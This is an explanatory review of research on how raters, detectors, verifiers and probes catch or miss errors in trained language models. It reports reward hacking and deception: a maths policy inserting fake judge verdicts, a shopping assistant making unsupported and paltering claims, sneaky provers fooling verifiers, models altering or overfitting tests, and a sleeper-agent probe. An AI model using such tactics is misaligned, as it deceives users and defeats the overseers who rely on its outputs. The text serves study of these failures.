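The repaired run is good evidence that this kind of training can raise correctness substantially, but the exact size of the gain is less certain. The training curves in the article's appendix start at 36% and end at 70%. A model that always picked one of the two answers should score about 50%, so some early responses probably contained no usable answer, and part of the improvement probably came from learning to finish in the right format. But 70% is far above what formatting alone could achieve.

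Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days. They argue that the task-specific reward model has the same defect, since its training examples also left out the story, but they did not test this claim. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. They object that the original experiment provides little evidence of how often the incentive takes effect in standard training with paid annotators.

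The defects they found in the programming experiment were smaller. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The programming result still seems to us the stronger evidence of misleading outputs, because most problems were intact and the reward copied a weakness that Wen and colleagues had measured in their evaluators. But the training relied on shallow testing rather than human judgements, and a model trained on real preferences might have behaved differently.

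### How much the missing story explains

Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team described shortened texts and limited information as aspects of realistic human evaluation, and that Wen pointed to earlier experiments in which human judges had not seen the whole text either. Chandna's team answers that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper did not mention the restriction.

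The reply is fair about the reward model. In RLHF, raters often judge answers about sources that they have no time to read or cannot see, such as the web pages behind a chatbot's answer. The reply is less convincing as a defence of hiding the story from the policy, because a developer who wanted correct answers about a text would let the policy read it.

Both experiments can be right if the original shows what a judge without the evidence rewards, and the repaired one shows that a better-informed judge can improve correctness. The run that reintroduced the cuts weakens the first half of this reading, because accuracy did not fall as reward rose even though the reward model again could not see the story. Lack of evidence was therefore not enough to produce the original pattern. The older model or the older prompts must have contributed, and Chandna and colleagues did not separate their effects.

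That run does not rule out a problem with the blind judge. The original drop in accuracy was only about two points, so there is little difference between "fell slightly" and "stayed near chance". More importantly, Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy. If wrong answers became more persuasive while accuracy stayed flat, the false positive rate in a human study would rise, but their definition would not count this as reward hacking. No human evaluators have seen answers from the restored-cuts run.

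The second half of the reading has a different weakness. Accuracy was much higher with the full story than with the cuts restored, and the two runs used the same model and prompts. But Chandna and colleagues gave the story to both the policy and the reward model, and a policy without the story will not answer better however good its reward model is. To measure the effect of the reward model's information, an experiment would have to change only that information and keep the policy's fixed.

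### Changing only what the rater knows

*RLHS* describes such an experiment with a shopping assistant. The assistant can see a table of features for three products, while the customer has to ask about them. In ordinary training, a simulated customer talks to the assistant, decides what to buy, and rates the conversation immediately. In the alternative, the customer finds out whether the purchase met their requirements before giving the rating. The assistant has the same information in both cases. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers in training, so the feedback imitates human ratings.

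The researchers scored each decision by its *true utility*: −1 for buying a product that lacks a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. With immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. Both rose when the ratings were given after the outcome.

The researchers then tested two trained assistants on 200 people recruited online:

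| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost identically straight after the conversation, but customers of the first assistant would on average have been better off buying nothing. The assistants' training differed only in what information the rater had, so this result supports the value of a better-informed judge more strongly than the repaired reading experiment does.

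The human test also has limits. Participants were assigned shopping requirements, chose from a short menu of questions and received replies written in advance. The researchers did not include an untrained assistant in this part, so only the simulation supports the claim that training on immediate ratings made the assistant worse than before. This training did little damage outside the shopping task. On a general benchmark, it lowered average accuracy on tests for made-up information from 0.44 to 0.43, while the assistant trained on later ratings scored 0.50.

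### What a model asserts and what it favours

The reading model had to choose one of two answers even when it could not know which was right, whereas the shopping assistant could honestly say that a feature was not specified. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how often models from the *RLHS* experiments did this. They took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each. The information given to the assistant showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it did not, or did not specify either way.

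| Assistant's information | Said the feature was present, before and after training | Said it was unknown, before and after | Said it was absent, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Averaged over the three versions, the share of statements that matched the assistant's information fell from 71% to 44% during training, while the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. The assistant did become more reliable about features that were present, so a customer who asked only about those would have noticed an improvement.

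A model could make more false statements because its estimates of what is true have become less accurate or because its statements no longer reflect those estimates. To find out which, Liang and colleagues asked the model the same question in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability it assigned to the feature being present. They treat this probability as the model's internal belief. After training, these estimates remained fairly accurate, but the assistant's statements to customers no longer reflected them.

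The measurement is narrower than the word "belief" suggests, because it comes from the model's output probabilities for a differently worded question, not from its internal activations. It shows that the same model gives one answer when asked directly and another when advising a customer, which rules out plain ignorance in many cases.

Liang and colleagues summarise the gap in a number they call the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth:

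index = 1 − | correlation between the model's belief and its claim |

The belief is a probability from 0 to 1, and the claim is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". An index near 0 means that the claims closely match the beliefs or consistently reverse them, as a systematic liar's would. An index near 1 means that the claims are almost unrelated to the beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285.

The index can also rise when a model merely becomes readier to say yes. Suppose a model gives four features probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of being present:

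| Claims about the four features, in the same order | Index |
|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.01 |
| True, true, true, false | 0.35 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.86 |

In the middle row, the model still says no only to the feature to which it assigns the lowest probability. Its threshold for saying yes is lower, but its answers still depend on its estimates. Since the trained assistant said yes about twice as often as before, some of the rise of 0.285 probably reflects a lower threshold. The distinction hardly matters to a customer, but it might matter to a developer, because a bias towards "yes" is easier to correct than answers that don't depend on the model's estimates.

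Training also changed which misleading statements did the most harm. Liang and colleagues studied *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training, a reply with paltering lowered the customer's utility by 0.49 on average, about as much as an unsupported claim did. After training, it lowered utility by 0.89, while the harm from an unsupported claim hardly changed. Raters have difficulty penalising paltering because every sentence in it may be correct.

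These labels are less reliable than the counts in the shopping table. An AI model assigned them, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators in 70–90% of cases, but the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. The increase in paltering was also much larger in the shopping task (57.8%) than across a broader set of 100 assistant roles that the training had not covered (7.9%).

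### A judge with all the evidence but less ability

The judge in the shopping and reading experiments lacked information, whereas the judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) had all the information but was less capable than the model it judged. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model takes the rater's place. The model being trained, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller Gemini model read each problem and solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

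Training on the judge's approval at first raised the policy's accuracy to 72.6%, from slightly below the roughly 66% of problems that the smaller model could solve itself. Accuracy then fell, while the reward kept increasing and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This matches the rise and decline in the theoretical examples, and means a short training run may look successful when a longer one would not. The repaired reading experiment lasted 536 steps, so accuracy could still have declined with more training.

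The policy's methods were crude. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted remarks that pretended to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake remarks. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A human rater would probably have noticed a fake verdict in the middle of a solution, so the speed of this decline can't be generalised to human raters. But the experiment does show that giving a judge all the evidence is not enough if the judge doesn't use it.

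Another result from the same study supports training on approval. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the policy to give wrong answers, its accuracy started out much lower. During training, the policy stopped following the instruction and began solving the problems correctly, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. For most problems, it was evidently easier to win the judge's votes with a correct solution than with a convincing wrong one. With the plain judge, however, reward hacking still began afterwards.

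To help the judge, Kenton and colleagues added a critic. The same policy was also trained to read the solution and argue that it was wrong, and was rewarded with the share of the votes that the solution didn't get. The critic kept the judge's performance stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

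Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards long criticism. Kenton and colleagues think that such training leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge by removing its step-by-step reasoning, the critic began to invent quotations. Adding a turn in which the solver could answer the criticism compensated for much of the judge's weakness.

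The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side, as in most human preference data, than when it saw one at a time. This happened because the judge preferred one solution to another for reasons other than correctness.

### Rewarding answers that people can check

Rewarding a model for true correctness avoids the flaws of a judge. This left evaluators better informed in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, but it can also leave them less informed. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

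Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They could do this reliably for the starting model, but they became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve. The reward did not depend on clarity, so nothing in training kept the solutions clear. Errors can therefore become harder to spot even when human approval is not part of the reward.

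Kirchner and colleagues then added clarity to the reward, using a much smaller model, the verifier, trained to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, earned a high reward for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. In the prover's "helpful" role these solutions had to be correct, and in its "sneaky" role they had to be wrong. After each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so that it would learn to reject the kinds of wrong solutions that had misled earlier verifiers.

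Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and correct far more often, though still less often than those of the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy lost by keeping solutions easy to check.

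They also attacked the verifiers by training separate provers to be convincing, with no reward for being correct. They counted an attack as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. A verifier one thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used in initial training, remained vulnerable until the fifth round of training. A verifier ten times larger than that withstood every attack after the first round. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

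The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds, and contractors caught fewer of them. The contractor result is weaker evidence than the results for the helpful prover, because it comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The method also depends on known answers, which the researchers used to train the verifier and to reward the prover in both roles. To use it on essays or medical advice, developers would first need some other way to establish which outputs were right.

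## Comparisons with statistical detectors and automated verifiers

Statistical detectors look for patterns across many words or many answers, while automated verifiers check each output against a fixed standard. Both catch differences that human readers miss in the same outputs, but they also miss others.

### Readers and classifiers on the same text

One of the best-known comparisons dates from before RLHF chatbots. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, studied text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Such a model gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampling rule then picks one. The researchers compared three rules:

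- Untruncated sampling can pick any token, however unlikely.
- Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely tokens, in this case 40.
- Nucleus sampling allows the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, in this case 96%. The size of the set changes from one token to the next.

University students and an automatic classifier each labelled 192-token passages as coming from GPT-2 or from a web page. The students had first worked through ten examples as a group. The classifier was built on BERT, a Google language model, and trained separately for each sampling rule on a large set of labelled passages.

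| Sampling rule | Students' accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus | 77% | 81% |
| Untruncated | 71% | 79% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the classifier's distinguishing advantage was 0.76 for top-k text, compared with 0.28 for the students. The gap was much smaller for nucleus-sampled text, at 0.62 for the classifier and 0.54 for the students.

Readers find it hard to recognize top-k text as machine-written because it contains few of the errors they look for. Each unlikely word has a tiny probability, but there are so many that untruncated sampling picks one fairly often. An odd word can lead to a contradiction or a sudden change of subject, which people quickly notice. Top-k sampling prevents many of these errors by excluding the unlikely words.

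People use unusual words that top-k sampling leaves out, so top-k text has distorted word frequencies. At the start of a passage, the 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of top-k output, while human writing needed at least 1,100 tokens to reach the same share. Readers rarely notice that rare words are missing, because every word in the passage fits, but a program can detect the difference by counting. Even a simple classifier that counted tokens and ignored their order was right 79% of the time on top-k text, compared with 60% on nucleus-sampled text.

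The pattern is less clear for nucleus sampling, which also removes unlikely words. The students did slightly better on nucleus-sampled text than on untruncated text, but they saw only 50 machine-written passages of each kind, and Ippolito and colleagues treat the two as equally hard for people. Individual ability also varied widely. The best students were right at least 85% of the time, while crowdworkers without the practice session did no better than chance.

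Each classifier learned the traces of the sampling rule it was trained on, so it could fail on text produced by a different rule. The one trained on top-k text was right 90% of the time on top-k text but only 44% of the time on untruncated text, worse than guessing. Students also caught some passages that the classifiers missed, including one that described Atlanta as an information hub of the nation's capital.

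This experiment varied only the sampling rule and involved no training on human preferences. It shows that such a change can make text both more convincing to people and easier for a program to identify, but it does not test whether RLHF has this effect.

### Detecting text from models trained with RLHF

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, compared three versions of Llama-7B, a small Meta model: the original, a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers, and that fine-tuned version after RLHF. One set of models answered questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and another followed general instructions.

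The researchers used two detectors. GPTZero was trained on labelled examples of human and machine text, while Fast-DetectGPT uses a language model's word probabilities and needs none. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen machine-written text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human-written one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

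| Task | Detector | Original model | After fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Answering questions | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Answering questions | GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Xu and Zubiaga conclude that RLHF tends to make text better and easier to detect. Their results support this for instructions, but for questions both detectors did worse after RLHF than after fine-tuning alone. Each score comes from only 100 machine-written and 100 human-written texts, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

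The researchers also measured quality differently on the two tasks. For instructions, a GPT-4 judge designed to imitate human annotators preferred the model's response to a reference response 1% of the time before fine-tuning, 9% after it and 21% after RLHF. For questions, they measured only the answers' similarity to reference answers, which fell slightly after RLHF. So detection became easier on the one task where measured quality clearly improved, but no people judged the outputs on either task.

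Length may explain much of the change. RLHF made the responses to instructions longer, and both detectors did better on longer texts. A reader could notice that the responses had become longer and more repetitive, so the detectors may have been picking up a difference that people could see too.

### A watermark that did not affect ratings

Researchers can test whether ratings respond to a hidden difference by creating one deliberately. Google DeepMind did this with SynthID-Text, a watermark that uses a statistical pattern to identify text as machine-written. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

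In its simplest form, the system draws two candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities. A secret key and the preceding four tokens determine a random-looking score of 0 or 1 for each candidate, and the system keeps the candidate with the higher score, breaking ties at random. Anyone with the key can later recompute the scores and check whether a text has more 1s than chance would produce.

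The winner has a score of 1 in 75% of cases if the candidates are different tokens, and in 50% if they are the same. If they differ half the time, a 200-token text will contain about 125 tokens with a score of 1, compared with about 100 in ordinary text. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary texts of that length would reach 125. The real system usually runs 30 rounds of this contest for each token, which makes the pattern easier to detect.

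The watermark leaves each token's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, so a reader without the key sees nothing unusual.

Google sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot and an equal number to an ordinary version. Across about 20 million responses, the two versions' thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and their thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test with another Google model, raters compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

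The trial is strong evidence that a statistical detector can easily pick up a difference that has no measurable effect on ratings. It isn't evidence that users miss faults, because the designers intended the watermark to leave quality unchanged and nobody asked users to look for it. But if a pattern like this were harmful, training on these ratings wouldn't discourage it.

The watermark is harder to detect when the model's next word is highly predictable. If the two candidates differ only 10% of the time, a 200-token text will contain about 105 tokens with a score of 1, which is hard to distinguish from the 100 expected without a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that RLHF can make a model's next word more predictable. RLHF could therefore make text harder for this detector to identify, even if it makes the text easier for other detectors to identify.

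### Calibration before and after training

A model's uncertainty also affects its calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. To measure calibration in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had a model answer the same question many times instead of asking it how sure it was. They grouped answers with the same meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 14 of 20 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence is 70%.

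The researchers applied this method to Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models on four sets of questions. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models, which had gone through further training, were not reliably calibrated. Preference training can't be the only cause of poor calibration, because base models also became less well calibrated when they reasoned step by step.

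Nakkiran and colleagues explain why learning to predict text tends to make models calibrated. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could predict better by moving some probability to other answers. Training should make this correction if the model can predict its own confidence before it answers. Ratings of single answers provide no such correction, and reward models may even encourage overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier research in which reward models favoured confident responses whether or not they were correct.

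In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1, to find out which stage of training causes the damage. They asked each version 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

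| Stage of training | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
| After imitating example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| After preference optimisation (DPO) | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with automated verifiers | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

Preference optimisation added the most confident errors, 363, but the other two stages added about 200 each. In the last stage, programs judged the answers, so the increase does not depend on human approval. The models also gave many more confident answers that were right, but confidence became a weaker sign of correctness.

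The 95% threshold applies to the average token, not the whole answer, so a three-token answer that only just meets it has an overall probability of about 86%. An error rate of 13% therefore does not by itself prove overconfidence, and the rise from one stage to the next is more informative. Huang and colleagues also compared five base models with their finished versions and found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after training. These figures are less reliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the finished models were more or less accurate overall.

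A program can easily measure calibration once it has a set of correct answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training harms calibration largely because developers don't usually measure it. If so, poor calibration goes unnoticed because of what developers choose to evaluate as well as the limits of human judgement.

### Variety before and after training

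Quality scores for single outputs do not reveal a loss of variety either, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of variety through the training of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the version from each stage. They generated 16 outputs for each prompt in 15 tasks and measured the average difference in meaning between pairs of outputs.

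The Think models learned to reason at length by imitating two other AI models. The Instruct models learned from a broader range of examples to answer directly. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with automated verifiers. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Models | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
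|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety occurred while the models were imitating examples, before any preference optimisation. DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct models than from the Think models, probably because the Think models had little left. These results count against human preferences as the main cause. However, the examples came from AI models that had been through similar training, so the Olmo models may have inherited some of the narrowness that preference training causes.

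Quality and variety conflicted most in creative writing. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, while the difference in meaning between stories fell by 63%. The Think model's wording became more varied over the same period, so anyone comparing a few of its stories might have missed how similar their content was.

Some loss of variety is an improvement, because wrong answers add variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct outputs alone. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. In mathematics, 57–64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83% did. RL-Zero's variety came with lower accuracy. These models solved 50–61% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80%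 for Instruct.

When a model's answers vary little, asking the same question again may also catch fewer of its errors. On questions about common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than using a single answer. The models kept repeating the misconception, so sampling more answers reinforced the error.

Loss of variety is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more varied outputs than the human-written texts they should resemble. Further fine-tuning brought models closer to the variety of the human texts, whether they had started with too little or too much.

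### What an automated verifier establishes

An automated verifier's verdict can be very reliable, but only for the standard it checks.

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, security, readability and whether the tests match what the user wanted |
| Citation checker | A work with these details exists in a database | Whether the work supports the claim that cites it |
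| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem |

A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee of the three. It checks every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so a persuasive style has no effect on the result. Human readers can overlook a gap in a long argument, especially if the rest is careful and fluent.

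On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63% of the problems in full and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and 14 other proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

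A proof checker will reject a sign error in a proof because the next step will not follow, but it can't detect one in the formal statement because it has no other version of the problem to compare the statement with. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A formal statement can differ from the claim it is meant to express. In ordinary mathematics, no number has a reciprocal of 0, and 0 has no reciprocal. Lean's standard library defines the reciprocal of 0 as 0, because every function there must return a value. If someone translates the first claim as "no number x satisfies 1/x = 0", Lean will accept a valid disproof that uses x = 0, even though the claim the mathematician had in mind is true.

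Checking a formal statement takes much less work than checking its proof, since a statement may be a few lines long when its proof runs to hundreds of pages. A proof checker therefore leaves a task that an expert can do carefully, although the expert must also check the definitions the statement relies on.

### Tests that misjudge code

Test suites can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. SWE-bench Verified, once a leading measure of coding ability, asks models to fix real problems in existing software and then runs tests on the result. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

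A test can reject good code by requiring a detail missing from the task description, such as a particular function name or error message. A human reviewer would see that the program works, but an automatic score would count it as a failure, and a model trained on that score would learn to guess the detail.

Bad code can also pass its tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has studied code that passes but that a project's maintainers shouldn't merge into their software. Maintainers also care whether others can understand the code, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it will cause trouble later. Tests that check whether a feature works seldom cover these qualities, and people with enough time and knowledge can judge them better.

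Two models can therefore get the same score on an automatic benchmark and still differ in the quality of their work. Suppose each model's code passes the tests on 80 of 100 tasks, but maintainers would merge 60 of the first model's changes and only 40 of the second's. Only the maintainers' review would reveal the difference.

A maintainer reviews code under very different conditions from most raters in preference training. A rater who compares two programs in a few minutes may miss bugs that a test would catch and poor design that a maintainer would reject. Running the tests first would leave the rater more time to examine the design.

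### Checking citations

Fabricated citations are a good case for comparing people with programs, because a database search can usually settle whether a work exists. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that GPTZero's developers checked the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, and found fabricated citations in 53. All 53 had passed peer review, but the reviewers may not have looked closely at the reference lists, so this measures what peer review caught in practice and not how well people can check citations when asked.

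Kim and colleagues built a test set of 2,526 references, some real and others with faults. The faults range from an invented DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication, to a title that differs from a real one by a word or two. The researchers asked several AI models to identify the faulty references, in most cases without a way to look them up. The table shows some of the results for one part of the set.

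| Checker | Faulty citations caught | Real citations wrongly flagged | Distinguishing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 0.21 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were equally good at telling real citations from faulty ones by this measure, but they made opposite errors. Gemini accepted about half of the faulty citations, while GPT-5.1 rejected about two-fifths of the real ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught nearly as many faulty citations as Claude Sonnet 4.6, mainly because it flagged most of the citations it checked.

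False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose a paper has 50 references and one is fabricated. At the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would probably catch the fabrication but would also flag about eight real references. DeepSeek-V3.2 would flag about 34. Someone would have to check every flagged reference by hand, and an author who accepted the verdicts without checking would delete many sound citations.

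GPT-5.1 caught more faulty citations when it could search a database, but it also flagged more real ones, because it tended to reject a reference as soon as one search found no match. Most models were also too quick to reject papers published after their training data ended, which is the same mistake of assuming a reference is faulty because there is no evidence for it.

The best results came from combining a rule-based program with an AI model. The program checked every reference against databases, and the model judged only those the program could not settle. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this combination caught 99% of faulty citations and flagged 4% of real ones. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the test set.

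Even with a perfect database, a checker needs a definition of a faulty citation. A reference may give the right authors and title but the wrong conference. Some checkers count this as a fabrication and others don't, and which checker ranks first depends on the definition used. None of them tests whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, which may matter more to a reader than the conference name.

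### Training against a verifier

When developers use a verifier's result as the reward, the errors it misses affect training in the same way as those a rater misses. Any output that passes earns the full reward, so training favours the easiest way to pass. Often that is doing the task properly, but a model may also learn to recognise the test inputs and return the expected results, change the tests if it has access to them, or write code that handles only the tested cases. The two-test reward in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues had this weakness.

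Verifiers also don't reward honesty about uncertainty unless developers design them to. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting doubt. If a wrong answer scored −1, guessing would average −0.4, and admitting doubt would be the better choice. This may help explain why confident errors kept increasing in Tülu 3 when verifiers replaced human preferences.

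The choice of verifier can also affect variety. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, while those rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%. Many different answers can satisfy a format rule, but a program must produce particular results to pass its tests.

Developers can correct a verifier more easily than a person's judgement. When they discover a missing case, they can add a test for it and run that test on every future output. They can also hold some tests out of training to check whether a model has learned to satisfy only the training tests. If it has, its score on the held-out tests should be lower, unless both sets have the same gaps.

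## Comparisons with probes and interpretability tools

An automated verifier needs a standard that a program can apply, and no such standard exists for most advice and explanations. Interpretability tools instead examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, which may contain signs of an error that do not appear in the text.

### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers collect examples with known labels, run the model on each one, and record its activations at a chosen layer. They then look for a direction that separates the two groups. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose someone has checked six of a model's answers:

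| Checked answer | First activation | Second activation | Score (first − second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Correct | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Correct | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The correct answers average (2, 3) and the wrong ones average (4, 1). Subtracting the correct average from the wrong one gives the direction (2, −2), so an answer looks more like the wrong group as its first number rises and its second falls. The score in the last column measures this, and a threshold of 1.5 separates the groups.

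Many probes learn the direction by fitting it to the labels, and turn the score into a probability:

P(wrong) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the direction, and b shifts the threshold.

The probe has to be tested on new answers. Suppose three new wrong answers score 3, 2 and 0, and three new correct ones score 1, −1 and −2. With the threshold at 1.5, the probe flags two of the three wrong answers and no correct ones. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 flags all three wrong answers but also one correct answer. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Here the wrong answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Xu and Zubiaga used the same measure for detectors of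 machine-written text.

A probe can detect only what the model represents. If a model learned a wrong date from its training data and processes it just like a correct one, no direction in its activations will separate the two, so a probe can't flag the error, although a person with an encyclopedia could. A probe can also learn a feature that is merely correlated with the label. If most of the wrong answers in the probe's training examples are about obscure people, it may detect obscurity instead of error and miss a false statement about a famous person.

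### A probe that missed ordinary errors

Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect the kind of wrong output that had misled their evaluators. They adapted a method that had worked on a *sleeper agent*, a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever its prompt contains a certain cue. The method needs only two labelled examples, one in which the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "no". The difference between the model's activations in the two examples gives a direction, and the probe scores each program the model writes along that direction.

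The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. Wen and colleagues added a small neural network, tried many settings and layers, and kept the best result, but the probe still did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model.

They say the probe scored correct and incorrect programs, so they probably tested it on the programming model. This matters because the reading model's input rarely included enough of the story to determine the right answer, so a probe would have had little to find. The milder defects that Chandna and colleagues found in the programming task, such as shortened problem descriptions, could have lowered the probe's score but are unlikely to explain a near-total failure. Chandna and colleagues did not retest the probe.

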